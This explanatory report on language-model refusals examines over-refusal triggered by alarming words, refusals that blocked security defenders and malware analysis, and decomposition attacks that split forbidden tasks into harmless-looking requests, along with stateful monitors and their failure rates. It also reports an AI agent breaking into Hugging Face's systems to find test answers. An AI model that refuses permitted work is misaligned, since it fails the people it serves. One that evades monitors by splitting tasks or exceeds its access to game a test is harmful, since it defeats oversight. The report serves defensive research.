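XSTest has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models on its prompts or similar ones. Results on the newer collections suggest that over-refusal has become less obvious but has not disappeared. Some prompts in those collections may also be closer to real harm than a question about a balloon, so refusing them may not be just a reaction to words.

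A guard model can do well on XSTest too. The best version in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) had an F1 of 92.9%, higher than Llama Guard 3's, though Llama Guard 3 is a much larger model.

The table leaves out requests that a separate classifier blocked. For Claude Opus 5, this classifier blocked another 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, nearly three times as many as the model refused. With both counted, Opus 5's refusal rate goes from the lowest of the six to the third highest. Users see a refusal either way, but retraining the model would not change what the classifier blocks.

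Jordan also found that word matching is a poor way to count refusals. Across all the test prompts, including harmful ones, a search for typical refusal phrases at the start of a response gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while the AI judges gave it 20.9%. The model often began with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Opus 5, the search gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%. Xue and colleagues used a similar search, so their percentages are rough.

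Outside these tests, a University of Chicago study of more than a thousand Reddit posts about AI tools found complaints from fiction writers whose violent scenes were blocked and from artists who had used ambiguous words. People mostly post when something goes wrong, so the study can't show how common such blocks are. Users generally agreed that the tools stopped obviously malicious content.

### The effect of a single word

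Researchers have to change a word and leave the request alone to find out whether the word causes a refusal. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita did this in *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) with eight open models of up to 27 billion parameters. They added one alarming but unrelated word to the end of each of 130 harmful requests that all eight models had answered. Refusals rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points.

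These requests deserved a refusal anyway, though not because of the stray word, so the researchers also tested 20 harmless prompts that one model, Qwen3.5-4B, almost never refused. When they added the ten words that had the strongest effect on the model's internal state, its refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than when they added neutral words.

The model could often tell that the added word did not belong. When the researchers asked Qwen3.5-4B in a separate chat to find the accidental word, it named the right one with more than 90% probability for 267 of 321 harmful requests with a word added at the end. Refusals of those 267 requests still rose by 33 points.

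In the test with harmless prompts, the model discussed the added word as part of what the user wanted in nearly 99% of its refusals. It seems to have misunderstood the word as a change to the request, rather than simply matching it against a list. A person would probably have ignored the word or asked about it.

The researchers then measured how far each of 71,583 words pushed Qwen3.5-4B's internal state towards refusal. To do this, they first needed to identify the direction of the push. They added 24 alarming words to 96 prompts, did the same with neutral words of similar length, and compared the model's internal state just before it began to answer. For a prompt *p* and a word pair *w*, the difference is

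> D(p, w) = h(p + alarming word) − h(p + neutral word),

where *h* is the internal state, a long list of numbers. Averaging the differences gives the change that alarming words have in common. When the researchers artificially added this change to the internal state, all eight models refused more often, and when they subtracted it, all eight refused less often. So the change contributes to refusals and doesn't just accompany them.

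The result looks a lot like a filter with weighted words. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime had some of the highest scores. The scores also predicted behaviour on new prompts. For 40 words from across the range, the rank correlation between a word's score and its effect on refusal was 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match.

The model reacts to individual words, but unlike the weights in an ordinary filter, the scores depend on the rest of the prompt. The researchers first measured them on harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse. When they repeated the measurement on prompts that it almost always answered, the two word rankings had a correlation of only 0.32. "Bomb" scored higher than 97% of words in the first ranking and 70% in the second.

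### Harmful requests without alarming words

If alarming words make a refusal more likely, a harmful request without them may get through. Safety tests can miss this problem because their harmful prompts are often unusually blunt. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined two widely used collections of test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, and found many phrases such as "steal sensitive information" and "without getting caught". Real attackers have good reason to avoid such phrases.

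The collections were also repetitive. At one threshold of similarity, only about 11% of AdvBench's prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school maths problems. A model that learns to refuse one prompt may therefore get credit for dozens of near-duplicates.

The researchers rewrote the prompts without the alarming language but tried to preserve the harmful aim and every relevant detail. They then measured how often ten models gave an answer that was both unsafe and usable:

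| Collection | Original prompts | Without alarming language |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.9% | 87.5% |
| HarmBench | 10.6% | 79.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.5% | 88.1% |

These are averages across the models, which included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The rewriting changed more than single words, so not all of the increase can be attributed to vocabulary. Some rewritten requests may also have been less clearly harmful than the originals, though the researchers meant to preserve the intent. Still, with increases this large, a low score on the original prompts is weak evidence of how a model handles someone who chooses their words carefully.

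The same caution applies to more recent results. In Jordan's tests, the six commercial models refused 60% to 98% of the prompts in three collections of harmful requests, including HarmBench and StrongREJECT in their original wording.

### Alarming words and dangerous subjects

When a prompt containing an alarming word is refused, the refusal may be caused by the subject rather than the word. Someone who asks about malware will probably use words like "exploit", and a provider may have decided to be careful with every question about malware.

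*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. All the prompts served a legitimate purpose, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The models refused 30.5% of the prompts with terms such as "exploit" or "payload", which is 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for the others.

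The researchers concluded that the models were reacting to similarity in meaning rather than to keywords, although these results look like word matching. They also trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse. A classifier that used only the presence of the listed terms or a claim of authorisation did little better than chance. Given one refused prompt and one answered prompt, it rated the refused one more likely to be refused about 57% of the time. A classifier that used *embeddings*, lists of numbers representing a text's content, did so 83% of the time.

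The two results are easier to reconcile after working out how many prompts contained the listed terms. If *s* is their share, then

> 30.5s + 11.2(1 − s) = 12.2,

which makes *s* about 5%. Only about 37 of the 291 refusals can have involved a listed term. The terms made a refusal much more likely, but they were too rare to explain most refusals. The embeddings don't rule out a reaction to words, either, because they also carry information about vocabulary. The other refused prompts may have contained alarming words that were not on the researchers' list.

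Refusal rates also varied with the type of task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. Differences between tasks may therefore explain part of the gap in refusal rates between prompts with and without the listed terms.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, controlled for the task by writing 47 protein-design requests in three versions each. The versions asked for the same kind of work on an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, or a toxin or other protein under strict security rules. Across 19 models given identical prompts, refusal rates ranged from almost zero to about 95%, so the wording can't explain the difference between models.

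A model could refuse often without being good at recognising danger. The researchers subtracted each model's refusal rate on the harmless version from its rate on the riskiest one. Grok 4.20 had the largest difference, 79 points, but ranked seventh for refusals overall. Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of all requests, so it must have refused at least 84% of the harmless ones, making its difference at most about 16 points.

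A safety policy was the stated reason for 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models. The researchers think these refusals came mostly from the service customers use to reach the models, rather than from the models' own reasoning about each request. This points to a cautious policy on biology, but applying such a policy requires some way to detect biological requests, and a filter that looked for biological terms could produce the same pattern.

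### Malware written to make scanners refuse

In June 2026, attackers apparently tried to use false positives to hide malware. Many software teams have a language model inspect downloaded code for malware, since it can often recognise suspicious code deliberately made hard to read. A new version of Shai-Hulud, a family of malware that spreads through public code libraries, began with a passage about weapons. SC Media reported that the security company Socket had found the passage in malicious Python packages that stole passwords and other credentials. Socket said the passage was probably meant to make an AI scanner refuse to analyse the file.

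The passage was in a comment, a part of the file that the computer skips when it runs the program. It had no effect on the malware, but a language model would read it along with the rest of the file.

In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026) gave one such file to several models. Every version of Claude he tried blocked the analysis, whether he used the chatbot, the API or a coding agent. Gemini blocked it through the API but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen analysed the whole file and identified both the planted passage and the malware.

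In the blocked cases, the underlying model had often begun a correct analysis. Cohen saw it point out the suspicious code and the planted text before a separate guardrail replaced the answer with a refusal. The refusal is dangerous if a scanning program treats a missing answer as a sign that the file is safe. Cohen recommends sending the refused files to another tool or a person.

The guardrail may not have been matching words. The passage was written as a request for help with weapons, so even a filter that interpreted each sentence correctly might have blocked it. The guardrail mistakenly treated the passage as a real request, when the scanner's user had submitted it as part of a suspicious file, much as a teacher may quote an insult without insulting anyone. The file contained enough context to tell the two apart, since the models that completed the analysis distinguished them correctly.

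Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes the researchers' warning that the trick is "not a magical bypass against static detection". Conventional tools that search for known patterns in code, or watch what a program does, still worked. Cohen's tests don't show that the passage got the malware past any company's defences.

A reader of Schneier's post pointed out that an attacker would not need a comment. Programmers can give the parts of a program almost any name without changing what it does, but a language model still reads those names as words. If a scanner refused a harmless program because of alarming names, that would be closer to plain word matching than the June case, because a name need not have anything to do with what the code does.

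### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the security team had a record of more than 17,000 events and wanted to use language models to help work out what the intruder had done. The team first tried commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the record contained real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names the blocked models as Claude Opus and Fable, and says the intruder turned out to be OpenAI models looking for the answers to a test.

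Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers, and finished an analysis in hours that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company. The security company Cisco Talos later cited the case as an example of a "safety penalty" on defenders and said the refusals had delayed the response. Hugging Face gave no figure for the delay and wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

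The case is weak evidence of word matching because the blocked material was dangerous. An attacker could submit the same commands to find out why an attack had failed or how to improve it. As with the question about the chemistry textbook, the text doesn't show which kind of person sent it. The provider's policy was to block such material when it couldn't tell, which protects against some attackers but also blocks people like Hugging Face's security team.

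Telling the model that the work is authorised may not reduce refusals. In the competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, the three older models refused 28.7% of prompts that contained attack terms but no claim of authorisation, and 50.0% of prompts that contained both. The models may have learned to treat such claims as suspicious because attackers make them too. Anyone can type "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), so a provider that wants to help defenders needs to verify who they are by some means other than the message.

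## Splitting a forbidden task into harmless requests

Many AI systems check requests one at a time, just as a blocklist checks words. Such a system can interpret every request correctly and still help with a forbidden task, because a user can split the task into permissible requests and combine the answers. Researchers call this a *decomposition attack*. People who run databases had the same problem decades before chatbots existed. In their simplest example, the user only has to subtract one answer from another.

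### Two totals and one salary

A company lets its planners query a payroll database for total salaries. To protect individual employees, the database rejects any query about fewer than three people. A planner requests the total salary of the five engineers, which is 400,000, and then the total for the four men among them, which is 310,000. Both groups are large enough, so the database returns both totals. The planner can subtract one from the other to learn that the only woman earns 90,000, although the database would have rejected a direct query about her.

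*Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlorer, 1983) gives a similar example about the only female professor in an engineering department. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton studied how hard it is to protect a database against users who draw inferences from the answers to a series of questions.

Raising the minimum group size doesn't solve the problem. If the database requires at least 50 people, the planner can ask about a group of 60 that includes the woman, and then about the other 59. Dwork describes the same trick with medical records in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*. Encrypting the data wouldn't help either, because the leak "arises from correct operation of the database".

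Sometimes a single harmless answer is enough. Someone who already knew what the four men earned would need only the total for all five engineers. In Dwork's example, a person who knows that Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman can learn his height by asking for that average.

To keep the woman's salary private, the database has to withhold one of the two totals, even though neither is sensitive by itself. Denning and Schlorer call a control "memoryless" if it judges each question without a record of earlier ones, and "audit-based" if it keeps such a record. A memoryless control, which is a stateless filter for databases, would have to withhold that total from every planner, including those who don't want the other one.

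### A task as a set of pieces

The salary example can be turned into a general model. Write *P* for the set of pieces that a task requires, *K* for the pieces the user already has, and *A(q)* for the pieces that the answer to a request *q* supplies. After the requests *q₁* to *qₘ*, the user can complete the task if

> P ⊆ K ∪ A(q₁) ∪ A(q₂) ∪ … ∪ A(qₘ),

which means that every piece in *P* is either something the user had at the start or something that one of the answers supplied. For the salary, *P* contains the two totals and *K* is empty.

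Now suppose that a filter judges each request alone. Let *g(q)* be 1 if it refuses the request *q*, and 0 if it lets it through. The filter interrupts a series of requests only if it refuses at least one of them:

> G(q₁, …, qₘ) = 1 if g(qᵢ) = 1 for any i, and G(q₁, …, qₘ) = 0 otherwise.

A filter that checks each request separately works like a blocklist, with requests in place of words. As with joined texts, requests that pass separately also pass as a series. The filter can prevent the task only by refusing a request that the task needs, which means refusing that request from everyone.

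The planner may also have more than one way to complete the task. If the database withheld the men's total, the planner could ask for their average salary and multiply it by four. The filter has to block at least one request in every set that would complete the task, so somebody has to think of those sets first.

The comparison with words is imperfect because a request contains far more information than a word, and a careless user may reveal the purpose of the whole task in one of its parts. The model also applies only if the user knows which pieces to ask for and how to put them together. Otherwise, that knowledge is another piece the user has to obtain.

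### When ordinary users ask for the same thing

Even a more capable filter can recognise the requests that belong to an attack only if they differ from those that ordinary users send.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people send an AI system the same question about storing chemicals safely, and ten of them are collecting pieces for a forbidden task. The other 9,990 have each sent a *matched benign request*, an ordinary user's request for the same thing as one step of a decomposition attack. A perfect judge who saw only the question would give each sender a 0.1% chance of being an attacker.

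The filter could refuse all 10,000 requests, none of them or a random selection. In each case, it would on average refuse the same share of attackers as of ordinary users, so its recall on this question would equal its false positive rate. A better model could estimate the 0.1% share of attackers more accurately, but it would give the same estimate for every user.

The question about the chemistry textbook had a similar problem, since the filter could not detect the sender's intent. In a decomposition attack, however, some of the missing information is in the user's other requests, which a monitor could check if it kept them.

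The argument strictly holds only when the two groups send the same text. Attackers may ask for unusual details or combine topics in odd ways, which a better filter could detect. Experiments would be needed to measure how often they do this.

### How splitting differs from a jailbreak

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce an answer its developer has prohibited. Suppose the film club has a chatbot that must not reveal how a film ends. A member could try to find out in three ways:

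| Method | What the member does | What the chatbot reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | convinces the chatbot that the rule does not apply today | the captain's death |
| Gradual escalation | asks about the opening scene and keeps asking what happens next | the captain's death |
| Decomposition | asks for the main characters and, in a new conversation, for the guests at a funeral | two lists, with the captain missing from the second |

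A filter that checked the chatbot's answers could catch the jailbreak and the gradual escalation, because both end with a sentence that breaks the rule, but not the decomposition attack, because neither list breaks it.

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinction. It also discusses prompts that break up a forbidden word for the model to reassemble. These prompts split a word, but they are closer to the disguised spellings people use against blocklists. The model still produces a prohibited answer, so a filter on its output could stop it.

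A common safety test counts how often a model gives a prohibited answer. A decomposition attack can succeed without any prohibited answers, so a model can get a perfect score on that test and still help the attacker.

### The idea in AI research

Glukhov and three of the same colleagues had described the problem a year earlier. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, called the method "mosaic prompts" and based it on the principle of compositionality, which they applied to whole answers as well as sentences. They wrote a forbidden text *w* as

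> w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ),

where the *e*'s are permissible pieces and *S* is the structure that combines them. If a user requests each piece in a separate conversation, the filter can check that the piece is permissible, but it has no access to the other pieces or to *S*. In a footnote, the researchers credit Isaac Asimov with a very similar loophole in his fictional laws of robotics, in which several robots each do something that seems innocent but together they harm a person.

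The researchers also explained why splitting a task often fails. A model will list the alphabet, which contains every letter of any forbidden text, but only someone who already knows the text can put the letters in the right order. Splitting is useful when the user understands the structure of a task but lacks some of its parts. The researchers thought the practical risk would have to be judged case by case.

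*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that an attacker can split a task between different models. Some tasks combine difficult but harmless work with easy but harmful work. A strong model will do the difficult part, and a weak model with few safeguards can do the rest.

One of their experiments involved writing programs with deliberate security flaws. There were 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, and GPT-4 judged whether the finished program both worked and had the flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the strong model, never succeeded alone because it refused. The table shows how the weak models did:

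| Weak model | Best result alone | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

"Best result alone" includes a test in which the weak model did both parts of the split task itself, so splitting alone doesn't explain the improvement, which also required the strong model's help. The improvement ranged from 4 to 39 percentage points. All these models are now old, and GPT-4 may have misjudged some of the programs, but such errors seem unlikely to explain a jump from 3.3% to 42.7%.

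Glukhov, Han and colleagues then looked for a way to measure partial success. In the model of a task as a set of pieces, the user either has all of them or fails, but an incomplete set can still make a guess more accurate. They measured how confident an attacker was in the correct answer to a forbidden question before and after questioning another model. If *p* is the confidence before and *r* the confidence after, the amount of information leaked is

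> leak = r × log(r / p).

The logarithm measures how many times more confident the attacker has become. Multiplying it by *r* gives more weight to answers that the attacker can rely on. For example, going from 10% to 90% and from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold increases, but with natural logarithms the first is a leak of about 1.98 and the second only 0.02.

The researchers used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry that the guard model Llama Guard 3 had flagged as unsafe. A small model split each question and put the parts to a larger model, while Llama Guard checked what went in and came out. For comparison, the same small model also tried an automated jailbreak:

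| Small model | Subject | Leak from splitting | Leak from the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | biology | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Llama 8B | biology | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Llama 8B | chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 |

Splitting leaked more in all four comparisons, although the difference for Mistral in chemistry could be due to chance. Llama Guard also flagged splitting less often. With Mistral in biology, it flagged an average of 0.34 exchanges per split question and 1.15 per jailbreak, out of about six. The jailbreak's task was harder because it required a clear answer to a question the filter had already classified as unsafe.

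The researchers also proved that limiting this kind of leak limits what ordinary users can learn, much as withholding a salary total keeps it from every planner.

### DecompBench

The early experiments mostly tested whether models would supply text. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested agents instead. Their DecompBench contains 253 harmful tasks in a simulated company, including financial crime, data theft and tampering with records.

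The researchers designed the tasks to be divisible. They began with 335 neutral actions, such as querying a database or posting a message, and 101 outlines of harmful tasks they had written by hand. GPT-4o then split each finished task into three to nine subtasks, six on average. The model received only the harmful task and a description of the company's systems, which is close to what a real attacker might have.

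Three guard models then judged every subtask without access to the rest of its task. They labelled about 97% of the subtasks benign. In a sample of 150, people agreed with these labels at least 94% of the time.

The remaining 3% is roughly 46 of about 1,500 subtasks. Even if each belonged to a different task, a guard model would have passed every step of about four in five tasks. Some subtasks looked harmless partly because they referred to information stored elsewhere in the company's systems. A filter that could also read that information might have flagged more of them.

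The researchers gave the tasks to seven agents, first whole and then split. They cleared the conversation after each subtask, as if each request had come from a different account, but kept any changes that the agent had made to the company's systems. A split task counted as refused if the agent refused any part of it:

| Agents | Result | Whole tasks | Split tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 | refused | 88.3% to 96.4% | 5.5% to 16.6% |
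| The same six | completed | at most 2.8% | 42.7% to 68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | refused | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | completed | 15.7% | 32.0% |

The six agents refused nearly all the tasks when they received them whole, so they could recognise the harm. They refused far fewer when the tasks were split, because no single subtask contained enough information to justify a refusal.

Models completed more tasks when the tasks were split, both because they refused less often and because smaller steps are easier to carry out. The second effect is clearest for Qwen, which refused relatively little to begin with. Among the tasks it didn't refuse, it completed about 21% of the whole tasks and 33% of the split ones.

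Most of the remaining failures were also unrelated to safety. Depending on the agent, 68% to 97% of the split tasks it did not complete failed because it made a mistake. The more capable GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did worse on the split tasks than the smaller GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers attributed to overthinking.

An attacker might avoid refusals by using a model without safeguards. The researchers tried this with a small Llama model altered so that it no longer refused. It attempted all 253 whole tasks and completed none, so an attacker with only a model like that would have good reason to split the work and send the pieces to a stronger one.

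These results come from one simulated company, and the larger models attempted each task only once in each form. The test also didn't include a provider monitoring accounts over time, so it measures the agents' own protections rather than those of a complete service.

### Questions that models refuse outright

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether harmless-looking questions give an attacker help they couldn't get elsewhere. Many older safety tests can't measure this, because a weak model without safeguards can complete their tasks by itself.

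The researchers therefore looked for questions that strong models refused and weak models got wrong. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept only those that several strong models without strict safeguards answered the same way. After all the checks, 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity questions remained. A weak model then split each biology question into parts, put them to a strong model and used the replies to choose an answer.

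The table shows the share of biology questions that the attacker answered correctly. "Best jailbreak" is the most successful of four methods for each model, and the last column is for the researchers' improved version of splitting:

| Strong model | Direct question | Best jailbreak | Split question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
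| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

Splitting had its largest advantage on GPT-5, which refused nearly every direct question and resisted jailbreaks well. Jailbreaks worked better against Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, which often answered the direct questions. Splitting may therefore become relatively more attractive to attackers as developers make their models more resistant to jailbreaks.

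Splitting helped by avoiding refusals, not by making the reasoning proceed in smaller steps. On a set of questions the strong model was willing to answer, splitting gave worse results than asking directly.

But many of the split questions did not pass as harmless. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%, whereas the agents in DecompBench rarely refused any part of a split task. The weak model may have written questions that still revealed their purpose. The strong models may also have been cautious about biology in general, in which case they would have refused some students and researchers asking similar questions.

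The researchers also tested how well a guard model, Llama Guard 3, could detect split questions one at a time. For the harmless examples, they split biology and cybersecurity questions that models normally answer. Given one harmful and one harmless example, Llama Guard 3 rated the harmful one as more suspicious 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For jailbreak prompts, the figure was 71%.

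Training Llama Guard on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 76% and 89%, so the split questions differed detectably from harmless ones. Even with this training, judging each request alone would give a provider many false positives, because attackers are rare and the guard model would often rate a scientist's question as more suspicious than an attacker's. Detection improved further when a monitor also considered the user's earlier requests.

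### Splitting in real attacks

Attackers already use this method. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations and split its work into tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own. In August 2026, Cisco Talos reported that some attackers whose AI chat logs it had recovered spread risky work across several sessions.

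Many attackers don't need to split up a forbidden task. Talos found that one of the most common methods was to claim ownership of the target system, and models often accepted the claim without proof. Others said they were taking part in a hacking competition or a programme that pays people to report security flaws. The espionage group both divided up its tasks and told Claude that it worked for legitimate security companies.

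Such claims had the opposite effect in the student competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, where prompts that claimed authorisation were refused more often. The two findings come from different models and different kinds of evidence. Campbell and colleagues counted refusals, while Talos examined logs that attackers had exposed by mistake and gave no success rate for any method. Those logs therefore can't show how often a claim of permission fails, or what share of attackers split their requests.

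A model that distrusted every claim of permission would also be less useful to professional security testers. In Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, Talos researcher Nick Biasini said that he had hoped for more protection, but that models were "in a tough spot" because they have to support that work too.

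## Judging requests together, and the limits of doing so

A provider can check requests together instead of one at a time. In the film club example, a monitor that still had the chatbot's list of main characters could compare it with the list of funeral guests and withhold the second answer. But the member asked for the second list in a new conversation, so the monitor would also need a way to connect the two conversations.

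A *stateful monitor* judges a message together with earlier messages, and sometimes with messages from other accounts. It can work well when the provider knows which requests come from the same person. If the provider can't tell, no amount of computing power fully makes up for the missing information.

### What the monitor stores and when it decides

The simplest stateful monitor keeps the whole conversation and rereads it each time a message arrives, so the amount it reads grows quickly. In a conversation of 100 messages, a stateless filter reads 100 messages in total, while the stateful monitor reads 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050. To read less, some monitors store only a running summary, the most suspicious requests, or a record of which piece of a forbidden task each answer would supply.

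The operator also has to decide which requests to judge together. A group can be one conversation, everything from one account, or similar requests from any account. If the groups are too small, the parts of an attack end up in different groups, and if they are too large, requests from several strangers can look like the steps of one plan.

Finally, what a monitor can prevent depends on when it runs. Before the model answers, the monitor can still withhold the answer. After an agent has acted, the monitor has more evidence but may be too late, because nobody can take back a disclosed salary total or a sent email. A program that reads the day's logs overnight can only help the provider close the account.

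### When the whole conversation is visible

Monitoring is easiest when the user makes every request in the same conversation. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025) studied this case and introduced DecomposedHarm, a human-checked dataset of split tasks. Its monitors are ordinary language models that read all the requests so far and estimate how likely the user is to have a harmful goal. They did better than monitors that read one message at a time, even when they used a cheap model. Mixing in unrelated harmless requests made the attacks harder to recognise.

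That summary comes from Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, who built a larger test on the same data. They took 582 harmful and 583 harmless split tasks from DecomposedHarm. The harmful tasks have three to thirteen requests each, with a median of seven. The dataset contained only the user's side, so they used the open model Gemma 4 to write the agent's messages and simulate its tools. They also made a harder copy of each harmful conversation by inserting harmless requests into about half of the gaps between requests. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts, including two further sets on refusals and on a different attack.

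The researchers wanted to know whether and when a monitor raises an alarm. In one transcript of 72 messages, the agent drafts an email meant to trick a company's employees into revealing their passwords. It agrees to send the email at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm between those two messages counts as well timed. An alarm at message 1 comes before there is any evidence, and one at message 71 comes after the theft.

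They tested 17 monitor configurations. The table shows four, all using Gemma 4 as the monitor. For the last two columns, the monitor could flag no more than 10% of the harmless conversations, and the researchers chose the best threshold for each column separately.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Ranks a harmful conversation above a harmless one | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag well timed |
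|---|---|---|---|---|
| the agent's latest message | the agent's action | 90% | 78% | 33% |
| everything so far | the intent of the tasks together | 96% | 96% | 17% |
| everything so far | the agent's latest action | 95% | 94% | 43% |
| quotations picked from everything so far | the agent's behaviour | 95% | 93% | 50% |

Reading the whole conversation clearly helped, and this held for all nine models on which the researchers compared the first two monitors. Inserting harmless requests lowered the share of attacks flagged here by only 1 to 5 percentage points.

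The first row is surprisingly high for a monitor with no memory. Many of these tasks include steps that look bad by themselves, such as sending the deceptive email, so a monitor can catch them without seeing the other steps. It would probably have more trouble with the subtasks in DecompBench, since guard models let nearly all of them through.

Nearly all the badly timed flags were too early. The second monitor in the table often flagged the user's request one message before the agent agreed to it. When the researchers counted only its scores for the agent's messages, its well-timed share rose from 17% to 41%. An early flag still stops the attack, so the timing scores are probably too harsh for a provider's purposes. But the researchers found that early flags were often based on preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and harmless users take such steps too.

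The 10% limit is a more serious problem because it is far too generous for a real service. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 1 in 100 flagged conversations would be harmful. At a 2% limit, most of the main configurations had no usable threshold because they gave too many harmless conversations the highest possible score.

The benchmark's other attack is *prompt injection*, in which an email or web page contains a hidden instruction for the agent. The monitor that judged the tasks' overall intent did little better than chance here, ranking a harmful transcript above a harmless one 52% of the time. The monitor that read the same text but judged the agent's latest action did so 98.5% of the time. Every transcript contained a planted instruction, but the agent ignored it in the harmless ones, so a monitor that reacts to the instruction itself can't tell the two kinds apart.

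Refusals caused a similar error. With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which it refused the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false positives because no harm followed, but a provider might reasonably want to know about a user who made such a request.

One model wrote all the agents' messages, and language models rather than people marked where the harm began. The main tests also did not include anyone trying to fool the monitors.

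### Several conversations from one account

A user who starts a new conversation for each request defeats a monitor that reads one conversation at a time. If all the requests come from one account, the provider can still collect them from that account.

Brown and colleagues, whose split biology questions appear in the previous section, tested two ways of judging requests together. The first kept up to about 100 of an account's most recent requests. It worked when half the requests were harmful, but failed when enough harmless requests pushed the harmful ones out of the record.

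The second method kept the requests that a guard model had rated most suspicious, however old they were. The researchers simulated users with 10 to 400 requests and stored at most 30 for each. A language model then judged from the stored requests whether the user was harmful. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, a harmful user ranked above a harmless one 86% of the time, compared with 71% when the model judged requests separately. With a smaller guard model, the figure rose only from 76% to 79%. Large numbers of harmless requests still caused many more false positives with every judge.

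Storing a few requests and making one extra call to a model costs little. But both methods depend on tracing all of a person's requests to one account, and opening another account is often easy.

### Related requests from different accounts

Some of the same researchers then built a monitor that looks for related requests across accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, designed it to run while users wait for an answer, so it can't reread all earlier traffic for each new request. It works in four steps:

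1. An ordinary monitor reads the request and its conversation and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Another model turns the same text into an embedding. The system compares this with the average embedding of each existing group, or *cluster*, of earlier requests. The new request joins the most similar cluster, or starts a new one if none is similar enough.
3. The cluster keeps its most suspicious requests and discards duplicates.
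4. If several requests in the cluster are moderately suspicious, or the new one is quite suspicious by itself, a language model reads them together and decides whether to allow the new request.

Suppose the system blocks a single request that scores 0.8 and reviews a cluster when its five highest scores add up to more than 1.5. Five requests from five accounts that score 0.4 each would all pass an ordinary monitor. Together they score 2.0, so the language model reviews them. (These thresholds are invented.)

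Comparing a request with a few thousand cluster averages is much faster than comparing it with millions of earlier requests. The language model is rarely needed, so about 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with an ordinary monitor.

The researchers tested the system on attacks in which a weaker model planned a difficult hacking exercise and gave small parts of it to GPT-5.2, each in a fresh conversation. They mixed these conversations with harmless ones in which agents wrote code or used websites. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its requests.

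| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | each conversation alone | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | clusters | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | each conversation alone | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | each conversation alone | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | clusters | 85% | 4.30% |

Clustering was better in every comparison. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, it caught 85% of the attacks while blocking fewer than half as many harmless ones. It also caught attacks up to about 30% sooner, though refusing one request may still come too late to prevent the harm. The researchers report that the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and a real service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

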